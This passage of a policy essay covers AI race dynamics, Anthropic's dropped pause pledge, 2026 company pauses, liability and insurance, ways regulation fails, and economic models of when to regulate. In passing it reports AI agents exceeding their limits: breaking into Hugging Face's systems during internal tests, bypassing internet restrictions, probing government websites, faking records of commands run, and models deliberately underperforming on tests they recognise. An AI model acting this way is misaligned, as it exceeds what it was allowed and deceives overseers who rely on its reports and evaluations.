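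Adding teams can make the race safer, however, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. When µ and enmity are both low, making every team's capability public can also be safer than having each team know only its own.

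The race in the model is dangerous even though nobody wants a disaster and no outsiders get hurt, so racing is a separate problem from harm to third parties. Liability would still help. In the model, a penalty for causing a disaster has the same effect as lower enmity between rivals, because both make losing the race less bad relative to causing a disaster. But the penalty only works up to the amount a company can pay.

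The model doesn't include a government. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and making agreements that let everyone move away from the equilibrium. A government would achieve the same thing by enforcing a minimum safety level on every team, provided it could measure safety. The model also suggests that publishing how capable each developer's AI systems are could tighten the race. Telling only a regulator would avoid that, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other.

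This shows that a race could be dangerous even among well-meaning developers. We can't use it to estimate how dangerous the actual race is, because nobody has measured µ or *e* for the AI industry and real companies make many decisions over several years, not one. To judge the actual danger, we have to look at what companies have done.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic was founded by people worried about AI risk, so it is a good test of how far a company's good intentions can be relied on. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of capability. Williams and Freund confirm in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pause if it did not have the required safeguards in place.

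Anthropic's policy did some good. The company says the policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse, which it activated in May 2025 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It gave three reasons: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. As an example of the last, it cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security against model theft "currently not possible" and says it will probably require help from the national security community. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened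 competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains the reasoning in terms close to the race model. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says the industry-wide part is probably best achieved by having third parties oversee all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

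People disagreed about how much had changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone at Anthropic, points out that Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but preferred an open admission to a quiet breach later.

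Anthropic's revision shows that a company that takes the danger seriously was unwilling to promise in advance that it would stop alone. It doesn't show that competition forced the company to release a dangerous model. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it feared, where a careful developer pauses and others race ahead without strong protections, had not yet arisen. In the same revision, it took on new duties that it could carry out alone, such as publishing risk reports every three to six months.

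### Pauses and appeals in summer and autumn 2026

Companies did stop some work later that year. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards models for good results) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

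In late September OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access. AP linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits during internal tests.

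These decisions are evidence of restraint. Shelving a finished product in a fierce market is expensive, and a company that cared only about winning might have released it. But OpenAI already faced a lawsuit and a Senate investigation over the July break-in, so it also had selfish reasons to avoid another incident. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the restraint came from concern for safety and how much from fear of the consequences. Whatever their motives, the companies stopped after something had gone wrong in their own systems, and they decided for themselves when it was safe to restart.

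Companies also began asking for outside help. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Three days later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised to do the same. Current and former staff also gave warnings. One Anthropic researcher quit, warning that AI could kill everyone, and people from the companies spoke about AI risk at a New York City Council hearing in October.

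Agreement was far from complete. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns without one, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5. The race model would predict this release, but it is also consistent with the essay, since a call for everyone to slow down together doesn't commit anyone to slow down first.

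*If Anyone Builds It* reports that in 2025 people in the AI industry often said regulation would fix things, while policymakers in Washington often thought the companies had their AI under control. The appeals of September 2026 made it harder for policymakers to believe that. The appeals are weaker evidence about which rules would work, because large companies can gain from rules that burden their smaller rivals.

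### The case for relying on existing law

The best argument for doing less is that most harms from AI are versions of harms that society already handles. ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, published by a technology think tank in May 2024, reviewed 28 common worries about AI and found that only four called for AI-specific regulation. One of the other worries is that a chatbot can leak personal information, but the United States had nearly 1,800 data breaches in 2022, and a person whose data leaks doesn't care whether AI was involved. A general data security law would protect many more people than an AI law.

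Casado adds that predictions of harm from AI have a poor record. He writes that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but that by December 2024 much more powerful models had been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He also saw no meaningful example of the predicted deepfakes swaying that year's presidential election. This is partly why he wants evidence of a new danger, such as the worms that spread between computers in the early days of the internet, before governments make new rules.

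Customers and insurers already put considerable pressure on AI companies to be careful as well. Trout, who wants the government to require insurance for catastrophes, thinks it has much less need to intervene in ordinary product failures. Developers win customers by making their chatbots more reliable, so competition pushes them towards safety. Several startups, and large insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb, have begun selling cover for AI failures. Having this cover also lets a careful company prove its quality to buyers.

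I find this argument strong for everyday harms and weak for catastrophic ones.

 

Casado was writing about models that mostly answered questions, whereas the agents of July 2026 broke into another company's systems without anyone asking them to. His demand for evidence is also hard to meet because developers hold most of it. By his own standard, a duty to test models and report the results should be easier to justify than a ban, since it would produce the evidence he wants.

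ITIF's count doesn't support inaction either, since ITIF recommends some kind of new policy for 23 of the 28 worries. For superintelligence and AI-enabled cyberattacks, it favours government responses that are specific to AI but stop short of regulation, a category that includes research funding and support for industry standards.

### When insurance can do the work of a regulator

Insurance is the most developed private alternative to regulation. In the invented example, an insurer that covered the full $10 billion would expect to save $100 million if the developer ran the test, so it could offer a lower premium for running it. Insurers can also inspect a company, refuse to cover it, or insist on particular precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use more than a password to log in. But an insured company has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard.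 Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

That is most likely for rare, severe accidents that hurt outsiders, because ordinary market pressure is weakest there. It also helps if the insurer specialises in one industry or is a mutual owned by the companies it insures. The liability rule matters too. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless, which courts often judge by comparing it with the rest of the industry. An insurer then has reason to bring its worst clients up to the industry standard but little reason to raise that standard. Strict liability, where the company pays regardless of fault, gives the insurer a reason to do both.

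American nuclear power is Trout's main example. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin the whole industry's reputation. They set up a body to inspect each other's plants, and a mutual insurer now uses its inspections to set premiums. This system works unusually well, but it is backed by a government regulator that can revoke licences. The inspection body once forced out a plant owner's leaders by leaking damaging information to that regulator. Insurance alone had not prevented the accident, since a private insurer was already covering and monitoring the plants when it happened.

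AI developers have no comparable system for catastrophes. Existing policies almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure and limit the payout for each claim. Trout expects insurers would mostly refuse to offer more than about $500 million of cover for catastrophic AI risks, and overconfident founders wouldn't buy enough anyway. He therefore wants governments to require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Under his proposal, governments would bar developers from using insurance companies they own, and would push them to form a mutual insurer by threatening to make the insurance industry provide the cover instead.

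A badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If it covered many companies and small harms, with low limits and plenty of exclusions, the largest developers would insure themselves and carry on as before. Even a well-designed one would leave gaps. Insurers have coped fairly well with risks they knew about but couldn't measure precisely, such as cyberattacks, and badly with those they hadn't thought of, such as the long lockdowns during Covid. They also can't cover a company against harm it causes on purpose, so the police would still have to deal with deliberate attacks.

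## How can AI regulation fail or do harm?

The gaps in liability and insurance are a reason to want rules, but a badly made rule can leave people no safer, or less safe. In 2023, when there were few AI rules to judge, people who worry about AI described several ways this could happen. Later events have supported some of their fears better than others.

### Karnofsky's case for holding back

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2023 that governments could play a crucial role in the future of AI, but that most ways they could get involved at the time made him nervous. He thought people knew very little about the situations that would matter most, so a specific rule might not suit what actually happened. He also thought governments find it much harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense. In his view, they leaned too far towards the "competition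 frame", which treats AI mainly as a contest over who leads. He wanted them to be more open to the "caution frame", which treats AI as a possible danger to everyone.

Karnofsky advised against premature action, including extra public money for making AI more capable. He still favoured several steps that he thought had little downside:

- hiring and training officials who understand the most serious risks;
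- funding research on how to make AI systems safe, through agencies such as the National Science Foundation;
- finding out how advanced AI is in other countries;
- helping AI companies protect their models from theft, and perhaps forcing them to;
- getting to know leading researchers and companies before a crisis;
- keeping open the option to monitor and regulate AI later.

Some of these steps carry their own risks. Intelligence on foreign AI could prevent a needless race if it shows that rivals are behind, but it could also start one if it shows that they are close. Forcing companies to improve their security is also regulation.

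His worry about framing AI as a competition has held up best. After the Hugging Face break-in, the official in charge of the president's new AI group spoke of the risk of not being first. The point about limited knowledge also looks fair, since Biden's 2023 order relied on safety tests, but in July 2026 a test itself caused the harm. The fear of rules that are hard to undo has held up less well, because Biden's order lasted only fifteen months.

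Holding back also had a downside, because the government had no investigators of its own at OpenAI when the break-in happened. Officials with the expertise Karnofsky recommended would have been useful then, but they would also have needed the legal power to get inside the company.

### Rules aimed at the wrong risk

A rule can make AI more dangerous if it takes skilled people away from the most serious problems. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of four short stories posted online in 2023, begins with Alice, who works on an AI company's safety team and suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. A regulator won't let the company release the model because it has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, so Alice's manager tells her to work only on that problem or lose her job. Everyone knows the rules are out of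 date, but nobody has begun to change them.

The rule does harm here only if it uses up safety work that the company would otherwise have put to better use. The story doesn't quite establish this, because the company might have stopped Alice anyway. She has already spent two months on her suspicion without finding anything, and her manager's boss is losing patience.

A commenter on another sceptical post, *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, points out that compliance can also divert a company's resources from making models more capable. That would slow the company down, which many people worried about AI would welcome. Compliance could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether it takes time from capabilities work or from safety work.

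Rules can also target the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both. In a wide range of the model's settings, a weak minimum that applies only to the specialist makes the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

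Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a rule the developer brings safety up to 5 and the specialist adds 2, for a total of 7. A rule then requires the specialist to reach at least 6. Safety could fall to 6, because the developer can now stop at 3, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference, and the specialist has no reason to go past 6. A minimum of 8 would avoid this problem if both companies stayed in business. In the model, suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance, because each can count on the other to do its part.

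This result matters because companies have often asked governments to regulate uses of AI but not the underlying models. An IBM executive told a Senate hearing in 2023 that Congress should regulate specific uses, not the technology. The result is only theoretical, but it is a reason to be wary of a law that puts light duties on hospitals or banks using AI and none on the developer.

Rules can also apply too late. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that they mostly take effect when a company releases a model to the public, though its staff often use more capable versions earlier. The EU's AI Act places some duties on developers before release, but tools that a company builds only for itself remain largely outside formal regulation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's internal testing, so a rule about public release would probably have missed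 them. The FRONTIER Act's drafters seem to have recognized this problem, since the commerce secretary's suspension power would also cover internal use.

Companies may also dodge a rule by changing how they describe a product. *Upcoming AI regulations* predicts that developers will present dangerous new models as slightly improved old ones to avoid expensive certification, and compares this to Boeing's 737 MAX 8. This would work only if the regulator relied on the company's description. A commenter agrees that the 737 MAX involved regulatory capture but notes that heavy regulation has still made air travel extremely safe overall.

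### Permits that favour large companies

In the second story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation*, an agency decides who may use large amounts of computing power. Two researchers want to study how a model works internally, in an experiment they say carries no risk. The agency repeatedly turns them down without explanation, but it approves huge training runs by AI companies and defence contractors. These large applicants have long-standing relationships with the government, and the forms suit their kind of request.

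The essay blames the way politics creates agencies. Groups with conflicting aims support the same law, so the agency ends up following procedures that may not serve any group's purpose. The essay cites American environmental law, which has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable energy projects.

This kind of harm requires three things: researchers need permission before they start, the threshold is low enough to catch small experiments, and there is no quick route for safety work. The FRONTIER Act doesn't fit this description well, because its threshold is far above the computing power that most safety experiments need. Mehta likewise wants duties to grow with a developer's capability and reach, so that small and open-source projects avoid heavy compliance.

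Even with a high threshold, officials can still favour some of the companies above it over others. Dickinson (2026) warns in *Law Proofing the Future* that officials can enforce technology laws selectively. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power could be used this way, because someone has to decide what counts as an "imminent catastrophic risk". A commerce secretary could suspend a critic's model more readily than an ally's. Published reasons and fast court review would reduce that danger, although a court may struggle to judge a technical claim in time.

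### False reassurance

A safety test can do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose a model passes an audit that misses a dangerous ability. Customers then give the model more access to their systems, and legislators decide they don't need a stricter law. Both might have been more careful without the audit.

Tests will probably miss some problems. Mehta cites evidence that models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognise, and notes that outside testers often get less access than a company's own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents faked some records of the commands they had run. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. That difficulty makes audits less reliable, but it is also why she thinks leaving safety to the companies is too risky.

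The narrow meaning of "safety" can also mislead people. Deepak P (2024) worries in *AI Safety* that governments and companies will give exploitative AI a "veneer of safety". A system could pass every test of whether it helps with weapons and still treat job applicants unfairly. An official who called it "safe" would be claiming much more than the tests support.

The White House accord could have this effect because it lets companies choose their own auditors, but it doesn't seem to have calmed people so far. Lau and colleagues report a November NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Members of Congress also kept working on binding rules after the accord. Future audits could reassure people more, especially if many in a row find nothing wrong.

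Companies would make reassuring claims about their products even without a government audit scheme, so the scheme should be judged against those claims. A compulsory audit that states what the auditor could see and test may inform people better than a company's own announcement. A simple pass mark is more dangerous because it doesn't show the limits of what the auditor could see and test.

### Capture by large developers

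The usual account of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Dickinson applies this to AI. A few large companies can gain a great deal from favourable rules, while each member of the public loses only a little, so the companies lobby harder. Regulators also depend on these companies for technical knowledge. The resulting rules may be easy for a large company to follow but too expensive for a new competitor.

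Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture more broadly in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They say it requires both a policy that goes against the public interest and industry influence that caused it. A company that helps officials fix a technical mistake therefore hasn't captured them, though it has influence, and a bad rule that officials write without industry's help isn't capture either. Under this definition, capture can also produce weak rules or no rules at all.

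Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They left out anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The most common answers were:

| Channel of influence | Interviews | What it can involve |
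|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Saying that rules would cost America a race with China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academia | 10 | Funding laboratories and research centres |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details about models and training data |
| Status | 7 | Using executives' prestige and technical reputation |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Shaping the coverage that policymakers see |

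Most of the experts who discussed the content of policy feared that industry would get weak regulation or none. The possibility that companies would use rules against their competitors came up in only three interviews. An expert in one of those interviews thought that barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured.

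The study is good evidence of what informed outsiders worried about in early 2024. It can't show how often lobbying changed a policy, and the table may have prompted some answers. Companies had also made much less money from AI by then, so they may have more reason to protect their markets now.

### What hearings and public comments show

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Ten witnesses represented industry, but Leach gives the total as both 16 and 21, so industry's share was between about 48 and 63 per cent. Senators often repeated three ideas that industry witnesses promoted: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it. Senator Blumenthal, for example, said he didn't think a pause in AI development would happen.

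Senators may have learned these ideas from industry, but they may also have held them already, since politicians have their own reasons to favor new jobs and American leadership. A senator's agreement with a company is therefore weak evidence of capture unless there is also evidence that the company changed the senator's mind.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines a more formal route, the written comments that federal agencies often invite before they make rules or issue guidance. One fear is that companies will overwhelm officials with technical evidence that nobody else can match. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 AI policy proposals and requests for information, then compared different kinds of commenters, allowing for comment length.

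Trade associations, civil society groups, government bodies and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses also weren't unusually likely to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues see little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

This doesn't rule out capture by other routes. A company with good access to officials may not bother to write a carefully sourced comment. The study also measured what people sent to agencies, not how the agencies responded. Its result mainly counts against the theory that companies win by supplying more documented evidence than anyone else.

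In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles about AI policy, published around four major events between 2023 and 2025. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common cases. But people can make that claim sincerely, and sometimes correctly, so the count is closer to a measure of attempted influence than of capture.

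### Industry lobbies on both sides

AI companies spend heavily on politics. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that their lobbying spiked in the third quarter of 2026. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two biggest AI election-spending networks put $50.7 million into that year's primaries. One network's largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Supporters of tougher rules also have rich donors.

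This spending has had mixed results. The industry's money helped defeat one candidate it had targeted, but the two networks largely stopped spending after the primaries. CCIA, the technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast. These defeats show that industry influence has limits, but it could still do harm, because a company can lose a public fight over a bill and weaken its details in private.

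Some of the largest developers want regulation. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes two Axios journalists who interpret Anthropic's and OpenAI's pleas as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves or each other in an open race. Political Wire adds that the companies may just want to block new competitors. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business doesn't need to capture these rules because it created them.

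A company can lobby for one rule and against another without contradicting itself. It may want a single federal law to avoid fifty state laws. It may also support a rule that requires what it already does, since the rule costs it little and forces its rivals to catch up. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described this motive. Such a rule can help both the public and the company if the company's existing practice is good, but it may make a low standard look official if the practice is poor.

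Big technology companies have also been less keen on regulation that protects them from competitors than Stigler's theory suggests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says they have rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades. It predicts that a central AI regulator will face pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry. A ban on AI legal advice, for example, might protect clients from mistakes but also shield lawyers from cheaper competition.

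A company's support for a rule is therefore a reason to read it closely, but not to reject it. The FRONTIER Act puts its main duties on the largest developers, so it probably doesn't favour them over small startups. It could still favour them over a new company trying to reach the frontier. Whether that matters depends on how compliance costs compare with the cost of training the model.

### Development moves elsewhere

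The third story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation* begins after a hit film in which an AI kills everyone. The United States closes its leading AI companies and bans anyone from connecting more than a handful of advanced chips. Researchers move to India and Australia, and China continues its own AI development. Within one to four years, AI is as dangerous as before, but countries that care less about safety now control it. The safety research that Americans did in the meantime is useless because they could only study weak systems.

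For the ban to backfire in this way, people and chips must be able to move, the new host countries must have weaker rules, development there must catch up quickly, and the delay must be worth very little. If the ban delayed dangerous AI by ten years, or if research on weaker systems carried over to stronger ones, the world could end up safer even though development had moved. The essay says the exact scenario it describes is not particularly likely.

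Regulation can drive AI work away without banning it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies facing too much regulation may move to places with looser rules, or redesign their products in ways that keep the risk but make it harder to see. Dickinson adds that work can move between fields in the same country. An AI company might leave medicine, where it could have done a lot of good, for advertising, where it would face fewer legal problems.

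The best evidence so far that AI regulation can be evaded comes from export controls, which Chinese developers got around by renting chips abroad. Lau and colleagues also report allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China. These cases show that people will go to some trouble to get around limits on something valuable. They are weaker evidence about safety rules, because moving a whole company to avoid an audit is much harder than renting chips abroad.

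Governments can reduce relocation by applying rules to any company that sells in their market, wherever it trains its models. This works best when the market is large and the company wants to sell its models. It does little to control foreign military projects or models that people can download for free. International agreements could cover more cases, but governments that see AI as a race may refuse to sign them.

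### Rules that outlive their reasons

Regulators face the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, they can still change how people develop a technology, but they don't know what its effects will be. Later they understand the effects, but so many people depend on the technology that change is expensive. Regulators who act early will therefore write some rules that turn out to be wrong.

Flawed rules do more harm if nobody corrects them. Dickinson describes how American agencies face so many procedures and legal challenges when changing a rule that they often avoid it. They may turn to informal guidance and individual enforcement actions instead. A company then has to follow both an outdated rule and an official's unwritten view of what it means.

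American AI policy has so far had nearly the opposite problem, since neither Biden's order nor Colorado's first AI law lasted long. Companies can't plan around duties that keep disappearing, and regulators have little time to learn from them. Karnofsky's fear could still come true if Congress writes such duties into federal law, as bans on some other technologies did become permanent.

A law can limit this danger by setting a date when it expires or must be reviewed. The preemption clause in the June 2026 draft, for example, would have expired after three years. Mehta suggests reviewing the list of incidents that developers must report at least once a year, with a faster process for new dangers. International banking rules have similarly gone through several major revisions. But an expiry date also gives companies another chance to weaken a rule that works.

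### Would these failures make extinction more likely?

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation* expects more than one of the problems in its stories to occur if governments adopt heavy AI rules. It doesn't predict that all the stories will happen, and some contradict each other on purpose. But to show that a rule would raise the risk of extinction, someone has to show that things would have gone better without it, not just that it would work badly. A commenter on *Upcoming AI regulations* raises this objection, asking whether the author has named any downside compared with having no regulation.

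In the second story, the large companies get approval for their dangerous training runs, but they would have been free to do the same runs without an agency. The agency makes extinction more likely only if the research it blocks would have reduced the danger by more than any delay it causes the large companies. The story shows that the agency is bad at its job, but this doesn't mean that it increases the risk of extinction.

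In the fourth story, a law bans unlicensed powerful models, which ends useful open-source AI. Everyone has to buy from a few companies, and three of them eventually take over most of the economy and much of the government. One character admits that AI was already enriching the owners of capital before the law made this worse. The main harm is extreme concentration of power. Licensing might even lower the risk of an accident if it reduced the number of developers, since fewer teams usually means more safety in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. Another commenter on *Upcoming AI regulations* thinks that leaving AI to a few companies would make a dystopia almost certain, and that avoiding a speculative extinction risk can't justify it.

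The third story comes closest to supporting the essay's conclusion, because the ban moves development to less careful people. But the result still depends on how much useful time the ban gains.

The essay's best general point is that any fix may have the same kind of problem as the original rule. An exemption for safety research, for example, needs an official to decide what counts as safety research, and large companies may be better at applying for it too. Even a flawed exemption would help if the official approved more useful projects than the original rule allowed.

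One commenter on *Upcoming AI regulations* expects AI rules to be the usual mix of many useless, a few harmful and a few helpful ones. Because so much is at stake, a single rule could matter more than all the useless ones, whether it is good or very bad, such as a ban that hands the lead to a reckless developer. The expected value of AI rules could therefore depend almost entirely on a few with very large effects, so predicting that most will be useless is little help in estimating it.

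## Do economic models favour acting early or waiting?

A government that can't yet tell whether an AI rule would help could wait until it knows more. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Waiting avoids adopting an unneeded rule that may be hard to remove, but it doesn't always keep more choices open, because AI might do irreversible damage in the meantime.

In most economic models of this problem, a planner who wants the best for everyone sets policy and can change it as soon as the evidence changes. The models therefore show what a very good government should do, which may differ from what a real one should do.

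### A choice over two periods

As an invented example, suppose a rule costs society 2 in each period it is in force. There is a 0.3 probability that AI is dangerous, and if it is, going without the rule in the first period causes a loss of 10. By the end of the first period, everyone knows whether AI is dangerous. The planner then applies the rule in the second period only if AI is dangerous.

Waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3, while acting at once costs 2. The second period costs the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. The planner should act at once, as it should at any probability of danger above 20 per cent.

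Whether to act early or wait also depends on how quickly people learn. In climate policy, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and nearby tipping points favour early action.

### Damage that nobody can undo

The best-known model of this kind for AI is in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024). Each sector of an economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a probability µ of causing a disaster at some point. If it will, the disaster arrives at a rate λ per year, and each year without one makes the planner more confident that none is coming. A disaster damages every sector that uses the new technology, in proportion to how powerful the technology has become.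 With probability η, a sector using the new technology can't switch back to the old one.

A sector should adopt the new technology when:

extra output now > µ × λ × η × lasting loss after a disaster

The lasting loss is the value of the old technology's future output, plus any future damage in excess of the new technology's output. As µ falls and the new technology improves, more sectors pass this test, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

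Acemoglu and Lensman use plausible numbers to illustrate their model. They assume a 20 per cent probability of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming, a 50 per cent chance that a sector gets stuck with the new technology, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The planner takes about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent a year.

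A better technology may need to spread more slowly, for two reasons. It would do more damage in a disaster, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them. But if the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

Companies count only the damage they would suffer themselves, so they adopt the technology too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, for example if disinformation harms democracy but earns money for social media platforms. A tax tailored to each sector would fix both problems. A simpler policy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind is better than no regulation, as long as companies ignore some of the damage in every sector.

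The model supports limits on using AI more strongly than limits on developing it. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate even if nobody adopts it, so delaying adoption never slows progress. It also assumes that a disaster harms only the sectors that use the technology. The model leaves out internal testing, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

### Learning by using AI

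Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only through real use.

Suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, but also does damage of 4 per period if AI is harmful, and the probability of that is 0.3. A benefit in the second period counts for 90 per cent of one in the first. Without learning, a planner would avoid AI because the expected result is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 per period. With learning by doing, the planner can use AI fully for one period and stop if it proves harmful. AI proves safe with probability 0.7, so the second period adds 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the expected total is −0.2 + 0.63 = 0.43.

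In general, full use is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below (1 + β)*b* / (*d* + β*b*), where *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and β the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the derivation gives a plus.) In the example, learning raises the highest acceptable probability of harm from 25 to about 39 per cent.

This depends on being able to stop. Gans compares four cases with a world where no learning is possible:

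| How people learn | If they can stop using AI | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Use more at first | Use less if optimistic, more if mildly pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Use less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

"Optimistic" here means that the planner would expect AI to do more good than harm without learning anything further.

Learning by doing can reverse the answer in the two-period example and favour waiting, even if the planner makes no mistakes. Suppose a rule prevents all use of AI, so that nobody learns anything, and an unregulated second period would also carry a 0.3 chance of losing 10. A planner who acted at once would keep the rule in both periods and lose 4. A planner who waited would have an expected loss of 3 in the first period, plus 0.3 × 2 for a rule in the second period if AI proved dangerous, for a total of 3.6.

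Gans's argument works well for chatbots in schools, because a laboratory test can't show how students will change their habits over several years, but not for a disaster that nobody survives to learn from. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments rather than a pause, to find harms while it is still possible to limit them. This makes sense if small experiments can do only a little damage, but the break-in shows that a test of AI agents can harm outsiders.

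A speed limit is a compromise between the two views. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that learns both by expanding a technology and by waiting. They find that a regulator who doesn't know what the company wants or how it learns gets the best guaranteed result by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap over time. This is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. A fixed ban would prevent any learning through use.

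### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as:

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. US policymakers value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so the value is about 6. With a 1 per cent risk and 10 per cent growth, society should stop when this value reaches 10.

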